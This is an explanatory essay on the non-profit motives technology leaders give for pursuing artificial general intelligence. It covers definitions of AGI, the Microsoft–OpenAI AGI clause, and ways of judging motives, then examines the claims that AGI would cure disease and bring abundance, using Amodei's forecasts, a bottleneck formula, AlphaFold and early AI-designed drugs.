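# Why technology leaders pursue artificial general intelligence: the motives they give beyond profit

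## What AGI is, who set out to build it, and how motives can be known

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several of the best-funded companies in the world say their goal is to build it or something beyond it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known, and it competes with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The leaders of these companies mostly explain their pursuit of AGI by motives other than the return to shareholders, which executives in almost any other industry would cite for a project this large. They talk about curing disease, ending poverty, curiosity, the danger of somebody worse getting there first, living much longer and, occasionally, machines as humanity's rightful heirs.

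Superintelligence, the step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. People who expect AGI to lead to it quickly usually think that an AI able to do all of AI research by itself would build a better successor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which is tied to his argument about disease.

### Two definitions and a contract

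OpenAI fixed its own meaning of the term in its charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. There OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine has to clear two bars to count. It must beat people at most of the work anyone pays for, and it must do so without somebody directing each step. Whether it understands anything is beside the point. So is whether the results are good for anybody: the hope that AGI "benefits all of humanity" stands in the same sentence, but as the company's mission and not as part of the definition. (By 2024 the company was also using a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Work has dropped out of that one altogether.)

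Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed an alternative definition that deliberately leaves out the economy: AGI is a machine that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century of testing. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total, the tests are adapted from those psychologists give to people, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total alone, since a system that scored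 90 per cent but could not form memories would in effect have amnesia. As of August 2026 they had published scores for only these two models, so their results don't show how the best current systems would score.

Both definitions measure AGI against human abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that a machine that matches it therefore isn't general either. The same objection applies to "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a phrase that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has used.

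For several years, a good deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter gave no way to tell when that had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, that the two companies had agreed on a definition in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors had a claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* gives a slightly different account of the same report, in which the systems must also outperform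 humans at most commercially valuable work.

If somebody at OpenAI says he wants AGI as soon as possible, what he wants depends on the definition. Under the charter, he wants machines that can take over most paid work. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, he wants a mind as versatile as an educated adult's, which might not earn anything. Under the reported contract, he wants, among other things, a business that can return $100 billion, though Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product like the iPhone can bring in billions without general intelligence. The contract is poor evidence of what the engineers hoped to make, because its purpose was to divide money between two firms.

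The clause did not last. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison takes this to be the end of the clause. By September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was calling AGI more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority.

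Brockman was speaking at the launch of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company made no such claim in its launch materials. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared Astra with the charter's definition and found it closer to the autonomy requirement than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one for automating multi-step workflows. The charter defines AGI by comparison with people, so scores like these can't settle the question by themselves. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has kept up an online introduction to the field for almost two decades,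 thinks that nothing can settle it for now. Because researchers have no agreed definition, Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, claims that AGI has arrived are "only personal opinions".

### From thinking machines to six laboratories

Researchers wanted to build general intelligence before it was called AGI. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed, in 1955, the workshop that launched the field of artificial intelligence, they envisioned machines capable of the most advanced human thinking. Several large projects then aimed at general intelligence, and all failed. According to Wang, the mainstream of the field turned to particular problems and special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original goal had proved so hard, and AI became a collection of loosely related specialities.

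Between about 2004 and 2007, well-known AI researchers and people outside the mainstream began calling again for general-purpose systems. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on the subject, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Wang dates to 2006 and others to 2007. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term to them. Around 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. Most of the field was not persuaded, so the enthusiasts started their own conferences in 2008 and their own journal in 2009. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as the original AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from the narrow work that had come to be called AI.

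They described the goal in odder and more intimate terms than OpenAI did. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which retells a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, two critics of the pursuit of AGI, quotes Pennachin and Goertzel on a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". This describes a new mind, whereas OpenAI's 2018 charter describes a worker. A worker is enough for someone who wants cheap goods, but someone who wants machines to inherit the earth needs something like a mind.

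The companies grew partly out of the same small circle through Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman four years after the workshop.

| Organisation | Year | Who started it | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (Google bought it in 2014) | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | To solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
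| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | To see the world safely through the transition to transformative AI |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | To understand the true nature of the universe |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | To build a single product, a safe superintelligence |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, inside Meta | To give everyone a "personal superintelligence" |

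OpenAI's founders and former staff started three of the other five, which is closely tied to the argument about getting there first. The last column doesn't mention money, which is typical of the field. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 active projects in 37 countries. The projects' most common stated goals were to benefit humanity and to advance knowledge. Corporate projects seldom listed profit, though the researchers presumed that many of them sought it. The researchers used only published material, so they could count only the goals that people were willing to state publicly.

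### Motive and justification

A motive is what moves a person to act, and a justification is the reason the person gives to others. They are often the same. A founder who tells investors that AGI will cure cancer may well be building it for that reason. But a leader can also give a good reason that isn't the motive, or sincerely believe a reason that is wrong. Whether AGI would cure diseases is a question about biology, laboratories and computers, and it can be studied without knowing whether any leader is sincere. Whether a given leader is building AGI because it would cure diseases is a separate question about that person.

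One rough way to test a motive is to ask whether the person would stop if the reason no longer applied. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were shown that narrow medical software could find cures just as fast as AGI, and he kept pursuing AGI anyway, cures would be at most part of his motive. Nobody can run that experiment. Most people also act from several motives at once and often can't tell which matters most. And "OpenAI wants" is shorthand for thousands of people, from investors to researchers, who may want different things. So the evidence is indirect, and it comes in roughly four kinds.

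Public essays are the most plentiful evidence of leaders' motives. They put on record, with a date, what a leader is prepared to be held to, and they open the leader's premises to criticism. But they are also written for recruits, customers, regulators and investors, all of whom the writer needs. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) admits that some of what OpenAI does looks strange, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and explains that this is "driven by our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". That may be true, but a company that hoped to dominate an enormous market would also buy computing power ahead of revenue. The purchases fit either motive, so readers have only Altman's word for which is true.

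Private emails and messages have the advantage that their writers did not expect the public to read them. They also date from the time of the decision, before anyone had reason to revise the story. But they are frequently written to win over a co-founder or a funder. Outsiders also tend to see them only when a lawsuit makes them public, as *Musk v. OpenAI* did, and then opposing lawyers have chosen which ones to show.

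Sworn testimony adds a penalty for lying and, in court, a hostile questioner. It is good evidence of events, such as who attended a meeting or who knew of a plan and when. It is weaker evidence of motives, because a witness describing his own intentions of ten years ago may misremember them in good faith, and almost no one can prove him wrong. Prepared statements to legislators are not cross-examined. In April 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, gave such a statement to a panel of the US House of Representatives. It described OpenAI as a non-profit whose goal was to ensure that powerful AI "benefits all of humanity" (Clark, 2018). The statement is good evidence of what OpenAI told Congress, and readers can compare the company's later conduct with it, but it can't show what the founders' motives were.

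The remaining evidence is conduct, especially conduct that involves personal sacrifice, which most people rightly trust more than words. But it can be hard to tell who is making the sacrifice. In 2024 Altman told students at Stanford that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, so long as it could pay its bills: "we're making AGI. It's going to be expensive." Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, presents this as a sign of how far he will go for the goal. It is one, but the money was largely other people's. Promises can also involve no immediate sacrifice. OpenAI pledged in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful, well-meaning project that came close to AGI before it did, but the pledge requires nothing of OpenAI until another project is ahead.

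Sacrifice is much more useful for ruling out greed than for telling other motives apart. A founder who turns down a fortune gives good evidence that he isn't motivated by money, but he doesn't show whether he wants to cure the sick, satisfy his curiosity or have his name in the history books. People have given up fortunes for all of these reasons.

### The motives other than money

Six of them recur in what the leaders of these companies and their intellectual allies say:

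- AGI would solve problems that have defeated people, disease above all.
- It would bring abundance, making food, energy and services so cheap that hunger and poverty largely end and climate change becomes manageable.
- Building a general intelligence is one of the great scientific problems, and some people want to understand it, or to be the ones who did it.
- Somebody will build AGI anyway, so it is better that careful or friendly people build it first (the race argument).
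- AGI would help people to live far longer and to enhance their minds and bodies, as transhumanists, who want to use technology to surpass biological limits, have long hoped.
- Machines would be worthy successors to humanity as the leading form of intelligent life, a view that goes by the name of successionism.

The broadest objections to this list come from humanism, the family of views that holds that technology should serve people and respect their dignity and judgement. Humanists in this sense deny that power or brilliance can justify a technology without regard to the people who have to live with it. They may be religious, and they may be enthusiastic about computers. The word also has older uses, for the Renaissance scholars who revived classical learning and for a modern secular ethics.

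Money is also a motive. These companies sell products and answer to investors, many of their staff hold shares, and no account of why they pursue AGI is complete without it. But profit needs less explaining than the other motives. It matters here mainly as an alternative explanation when a leader attributes to benevolence or curiosity something that a person interested only in profit would also have done.

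## Curing disease: the argument that AGI would solve problems people cannot

The case for AGI is most attractive when it is about disease, because almost nobody objects to curing cancer. Proponents argue that many diseases remain incurable because biology is too hard for the limited number of people who are good at it. A machine that could do the work of the best scientists, in millions of copies, would end that shortage, so they say the quickest way to cure diseases is to build the machine first. This assumes that medicine is mainly short of intelligence. If it is mostly short of something else, such as time or willing patients, the machine would help much less.

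### The last invention

The idea that one invention could make the rest is older than any of the AI companies. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, gave talks on artificial intelligence in 1962 and 1963 and turned them into a paper, as flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* recounts. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention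 people need ever make.

He attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Even so, he wrote that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. The condition appears in Bookmate's text of the passage but not in organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

Good defines the machine as one that beats people at every intellectual task, so it must also beat them at designing machines. The definition doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to design. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. They would then have to expand the whole economy, which people and machines are already doing. A related doubt is that AI will stay weak because harder computations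 need steeply rising resources. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionately large gains, and that an AI can draw on extra resources.

Good's conclusion is about invention, which leaves a further gap when it is applied to disease. After a drug is invented, researchers still have to test it on cells, then on animals, then on people, and wait for the results.

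### Solve intelligence, then everything else

Demis Hassabis's version of the argument does not rely on an intelligence explosion. When he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, the business plan had two steps, "Solve intelligence" and "Use it to solve everything else". He recalled in a conversation with Stanford University's president, published by McDowell (2026), that people had been quite confused by the pitch. Solving intelligence meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding intelligence along the way, and "everything else" meant science and medicine first. He was drawn to more big questions than he could hope to tackle in one lifetime, from the nature of time to consciousness, so he decided to build a tool that would help the best scientists with all of them.

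This strategy is appealing because researchers can develop one tool and use it everywhere. It fails to the extent that the fields in "everything else" are stuck for different reasons. Hassabis deals with this partly by choosing problems whose solutions open up whole new branches of research, which *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) calls "root node problems". Drug discovery is one of those branches. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that Google's parent spun out of DeepMind's work on proteins. Fortune describes its aim as solving all disease with AI. He hopes it can cut drug discovery from years to months or even weeks, and the cost of a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less.

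### A century of biology in a decade

Hassabis describes a direction but forecasts little. Dario Amodei has given the fullest forecast from the head of an AI company. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he presents his predictions as educated guesses.

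Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years starts when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work on its own for days or weeks, and it runs in millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he still placed it in the near future and considered it likely if current trends held for another year or two. By his own account, the 5 to 10 years have not begun, so nobody can yet check the forecast against events.

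What would such a machine add? Amodei borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return, which is how much more gets done when somebody adds one ingredient and everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way a field may or may not gain much from more intelligence, and Amodei lists five things that can get in the way:

- The outside world is slow. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
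- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, however much computing power one has.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the conduct of governments. Clinical trials have legal requirements, for instance.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light.

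He thinks the first three are the main limits on biology, and that human constraints matter later, when trials start. He also thinks every barrier except physical law will weaken with time. For example, a clever enough biologist might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

Amodei expects high returns from more intelligence because he thinks a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. These are mostly methods, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes in living organisms. He guesses that biologists make about one major discovery like this a year, and that together these account for more than half of all progress. He gives three signs that a shortage of talent limits the rate of such discoveries. First, a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Second, many came years later than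 they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Third, the successful projects were often small and seemed unpromising, so money can't have been what mattered most. He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

Each of the three signs is some evidence for Amodei's argument, but each has another explanation. The same people may make several discoveries because the first one brought them funding, good students and a well-equipped laboratory. A discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have looked like one of many dull possibilities at the time. Historians remember the small projects that worked, but showing that small projects do especially well would also require counting the ones that failed, which Amodei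 doesn't do.

Biologists who doubt the value of AI often say that it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways of measuring things. His reply is fair if powerful AI fits that definition, but it makes his forecast depend on the machine doing nearly everything a biologist does, which is much more than analysing data.

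Amodei expects a tenfold rate of discovery to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, although he adds that eradicating them everywhere depends on overcoming poverty. He also expects cures for most genetic disease and most mental illness, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of at least 95 per cent in both new cancer cases and cancer deaths. He expects human lifespan to double, which some people want for its own sake. He admits that these predictions lack a rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in their details.

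Amodei bases his cancer forecast on the trend in death rates, which have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. If that continued for 100 years, death rates would be about 87 per cent lower. A fall of 95 per cent would take nearly 150 years. Fitting a century of the present trend into a decade would therefore achieve a great deal but fall short of the 95 per cent he forecasts, and the rest would have to come from discoveries that lower death rates faster than the trend. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which laboratory research would not speed up.

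### How much the slow parts matter

Amodei's list of barriers has a simple mathematical counterpart. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it. The same reasoning applies to any project with a part that AI can't speed up.

Suppose that a project takes one unit of time. AI can't hasten a share *s* of the work, so that share takes as long as before. It does the rest, 1 − *s*, at *k* times the old speed, so the rest now takes (1 − *s*)/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

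speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If *k* = 100, the top of Amodei's range for how fast powerful AI would work, and AI can't speed up a tenth of the project, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109, of its original time. That makes it about nine times faster.

The last column of the table applies the formula to a real delay, starting from 7.5 years. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline at both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency.

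| Share AI can't hasten (*s*) | Speed-up, *k* = 10 | Speed-up, *k* = 100 | Speed-up, *k* without limit | 7.5 years becomes (*k* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | about 10 months |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 years |

If AI can't speed up half the work, a machine that does the rest a hundred times faster saves about half the time, and so does an infinitely fast one. Making the machine more intelligent then helps little unless it also reduces *s*, the share of the work AI can't speed up. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is impossible if *s* is more than a tenth, at least when the steps must be done one after another.

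Nobody has measured *s* for clinical trials. In his 2024 essay, Amodei supposes that a drug that works really well could get through them in about a year. Going from 7.5 years to one year implies an *s* of roughly 0.12. His main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and which he thinks they arguably should have approved in about two. Researchers could test these vaccines unusually quickly because the virus was so widespread that, within months, enough volunteers had caught it to compare those who got the vaccine with those who didn't. Testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's can take decades, because researchers must wait to see which healthy people develop the disease.

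Amodei makes a good point that much of the slowness of trials comes from drugs that barely work, because researchers need a great many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number they need falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. In the 2026 essay he also asks regulators to prepare for AI methods that would replace some of the slow steps, such as simulations of how a drug moves through the body, predictions of toxicity instead of tests on several animal species, and early biological signs of benefit that could stand in for the final outcome. Each of these would make *s* in the formula smaller. Without reform, he writes, AI would "simply jam or overload this system".

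The formula is also too pessimistic in one respect. It gives the time one drug takes but does not account for how many are being developed at the same time. If a thousand promising drugs enter trials together and each takes 3.8 years, patients get all the successful ones after 3.8 years. Copies of an AI can work in parallel, but adding more copies does not make a patient's tumour respond sooner. This is why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but strongly doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one.

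Working in parallel helps less when each attempt depends on the results of the one before. If trials take 7.5 years, a decade allows one full round. At *s* = 0.5 there is time for two rounds, at 0.3 for four, and at 0.1 for twelve. Amodei thinks a drug needs only "a few tries", which fits the middle case if discovery takes almost no time. But the rounds compete for patients, hospitals and inspectors, and a rare cancer may have fewer patients than there are drugs to test.

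Some readers think Amodei sets the limits much too tightly. In a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that he treats AI as if it would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for years after overtaking them. Another suggested that humanlike robots alone could speed up real-life experiments at least tenfold. Amodei had already accepted in a footnote that powerful AI would probably build more powerful AI, but argued that factors other than intelligence would limit the effect. The two sides disagree about whether AI can reduce *s* in the table. If *s* stays where it is, Amodei is right that extra intelligence soon stops mattering. His critics think enough intelligence would drive *s* towards zero, but they have not explained how this would happen for trials in humans.

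### What AI has done for medicine so far

The best evidence that machines can solve biological problems that people had been unable to solve is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what it does. Hassabis and Manyika estimate that an average protein could take roughly 10 to the power of 300 shapes, so no computer could try them all. Working out a single structure by experiment could take years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the roughly 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out, and it learned to narrow the search and produce a plausible structure within seconds.

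In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. DeepMind then predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science and released them in a free public database. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. He told his Stanford audience that three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold.

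Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Before taking on a problem with today's AI, Hassabis looks for three things: a search through a vast number of possibilities, enough data to learn from or a simulator that can generate more, and a clear goal, such as finding the shape with the least free energy. Protein folding had all three, thanks to decades of laboratory work by other people. A disease like Alzheimer's, whose cause is still in dispute, has no agreed goal. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that AI can solve a problem once biologists have supplied the data and the goal, but weaker evidence that it can do that earlier work itself.

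Knowing a protein's shape is also far from having a medicine, so controlled trials in patients are more direct evidence that AI can help treat disease. One of the most advanced drugs designed with AI is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after a full breath than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging because patients with the disease normally only get worse. But the highest-dose group had just 18 people, the trial was mainly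 a test of safety, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether the drug helps people live longer.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Dermatology*, reported a 12-week trial with 259 patients. The severity of the disease fell by at least three quarters in 68 per cent of patients on the second-highest dose, and in 6 per cent of those on placebo. In December 2025 its owner, the drug company Takeda, announced that the drug had also succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Whether AI discovered it depends partly on what counts as AI discovery, since its designers relied heavily on physics simulations of molecules as well as machine learning. Doctors also already had several effective drugs for psoriasis. Neither drug, then, is a cure for a disease that had defeated human science, and testing them on patients took the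 usual amount of time.

General systems, the kind AGI's advocates have in mind, have done well in mathematics. In a conversation published in early 2026, Hassabis pointed to Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. He added that such systems could still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when the wording of a question changed slightly, which a human mathematician wouldn't do.

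Success in mathematics is poor evidence about medicine, though. A mathematician needs no cells or volunteers, and a computer can check a formal proof quickly, so for mathematics *s* is close to zero. One would therefore expect intelligence to bring the highest returns in mathematics and bottlenecks to matter least there. Hassabis also said that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that AI systems did not yet have that kind of creativity. An AI that solved problems set by other people would not be enough to change his mind.

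Hassabis himself seems dissatisfied with the record. McDowell quotes him as saying that there should be "20 AlphaFolds" and that the industry has to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer".

### Could specialised AI find the cures without AGI?

AlphaFold is a narrow system that predicts protein structures, and rentosertib and zasocitinib also came out of software made for drug discovery. If tools like these are what helps medicine, a company that wants to cure disease could build more of them without pursuing AGI.

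Hassabis, who is trying to build AGI, has made one of the best statements of this objection. In the Stanford conversation he said that, if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have had AGI built in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where the best researchers would criticise one another's ideas and understand each step before taking the next. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but people would have benefited in the meantime, because researchers would have used parts of the technology to build specialised systems, "like more AlphaFolds, curing diseases". In his view chatbots ended that plan by turning AI into a commercial product and setting off a race.

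Critics who raise this objection accept that cures matter, and even that AGI would eventually help find them, but they deny that the sick need AGI soon. They argue that general systems bring dangers that a protein predictor doesn't, so someone who cared only about the sick would build specialised tools now and develop AGI more slowly.

Amodei has a reply, though it is mostly in his footnotes. He expects general AI to design better computational tools like AlphaFold, among other things. Before a specialised tool can be built, somebody has to notice that a problem is ready to be solved, collect the data and work out the method. If people who can do this are scarce, a general AI that does it would produce many more AlphaFolds than human researchers could. The reply also fits Hassabis's three conditions. Many diseases don't yet meet them, and for those diseases biologists need somebody to turn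 a poorly defined problem into one that software can solve. That takes judgement across several fields, which specialised systems lack.

The two kinds of AI are also more closely connected than the objection implies. DeepMind started AlphaFold right after its Go-playing program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and used ideas from that program. A laboratory that had never tried to build general intelligence might not have built AlphaFold.

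The other drawback of Hassabis's slower path is delay. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization, so if curing it required AGI, waiting ten more years would mean close to a hundred million deaths. That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that AGI would cure almost all cancer as soon as it arrived, with no years of trials, and that specialised tools would achieve nothing in the meantime. The more those tools achieve, the fewer deaths the delay would cause, and those deaths would have to be weighed against any gain in safety from the extra decade.

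On present evidence, the objection is strongest for diseases that biologists understand well enough to say what a drug should do. Specialised software has begun to produce results for these diseases, and the slow part is the trial, which AGI would shorten only as far as *s* allows. Amodei's reply is strongest for diseases that nobody understands, where the hope is that a general intelligence would find the cause. No AI system has yet found the cause of a major disease.

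Hassabis thinks specialised systems could have delivered cures while AGI took longer, but he would still have built AGI. He says it always seemed to him the most fascinating and important thing to spend a life on, and that he would have pursued it in a university if DeepMind had failed. So cures may well be a large part of why he wants AGI, but they aren't the only reason.

Amodei explains in his essay that he usually talks about risks because AI's development and many of its benefits seem inevitable, driven by "powerful market forces", while people can still change how large the risks are. If that is right, many of the cures he describes would probably come without Anthropic. They may be a good reason for the world to want powerful AI, but they can't explain why Anthropic should build it. To justify that, he needs the race argument, that careful people should build it first.

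## Food, climate and poverty: the promise of abundance

The promise of abundance is that cheap goods and energy would relieve hunger, poverty and climate change. It depends mostly on lowering costs, whereas the argument about disease depends on discovery.

For problems like these, economists look for the binding constraint, the shortage that is holding back progress. It might be a lack of knowledge, money, infrastructure or political will, and AGI would help with some of these much more than with others.

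### Half the price every two years

Altman (2021) named *Moore's Law for Everything* after the trend in computer chips, which for decades became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He invited readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a $100 weekly food bill would fall to about ten cents after 20 years.

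His reasoning starts from labour, which he calls the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain. If machines do the work, that cost falls towards zero. If robots build a house on land you already own, using solar power and materials they dig up and refine on the spot, the house costs about as much as renting the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent is low too.

This argument is weakest for costs other than labour. If wages make up 60 per cent of the price of a house, free labour cuts the price by 60 per cent, a little over one halving, and then the price stops falling. (This is the bottleneck problem from medicine, with money in place of time.) Altman's answer is that the other 40 per cent includes labour further up the supply chain, since cement and timber also take a lot of work to produce. That is true of many goods but not of land. In the same essay he expects land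 to gain value faster than it has in the past, because it is one of the few truly finite assets, and the person in his example already owns some. The argument also doesn't settle what the owners of the robots will charge, which depends on how much competition they face.

The best evidence of collapsing prices so far comes from AI itself. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected the cost of intelligence to end up near the cost of electricity, and thought that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the phrase "too cheap to meter" famous in 1954, when he predicted that electricity would become so. People still pay electricity bills because cheap nuclear fuel did little to reduce the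 cost of power stations and wires, which made up most of the total.

Altman also wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". For much of the world's hunger, good governance is the hardest of these conditions to meet.

Sam Altman makes his most sweeping promises in *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes him predicting "massive prosperity", and Capital Brief quotes his list of triumphs that he thinks will eventually become commonplace, including "fixing the climate" and discovering all of physics. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if AI stays scarce, people may fight wars over it and it may become a tool for the rich. He proposed making computing power cheaper, which requires a lot of chips and energy. The warning may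 well be right, but it also supports building what OpenAI wants to build.

### Twenty per cent a year

Amodei was more doubtful. In his 2024 essay he was more confident that AI could invent technologies than that it could spread their benefits, because "the economy involves a lot of constraints from humans". He meant corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments. He also doubted that even a very capable AI could centrally plan an economy, or that governments should let it try.

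Amodei bases his hope on several East Asian economies that grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late 20th century, after planners made a few important decisions well, such as favouring exports. He thinks that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better, and that new technology might add another 10 points by spreading on its own, as mobile phones did in sub-Saharan Africa. He calls the resulting growth of 20 per cent a year a dream scenario that will not happen by default. At that rate, he writes, annual income in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 a head to China's present level, roughly $13,000, in 5 to 10 years.

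| Yearly growth in income per head | Where the rate comes from | Years from $2,000 to $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Roughly sub-Saharan Africa's recent pace | about 126 |
| 10% | East Asia's fastest decades | about 20 |
| 20% | Amodei's dream scenario | about 10 |

So his figures are consistent only at the far end of his range, and only if he means growth per head. If he means growth of the whole economy, catching up takes about 12 years, because the region's population grows by about 2.5 per cent a year. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the present income of the United States, about $75,000 a head. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start from about $12,000. China and Mexico qualify, but India, at under $3,000, doesn't.

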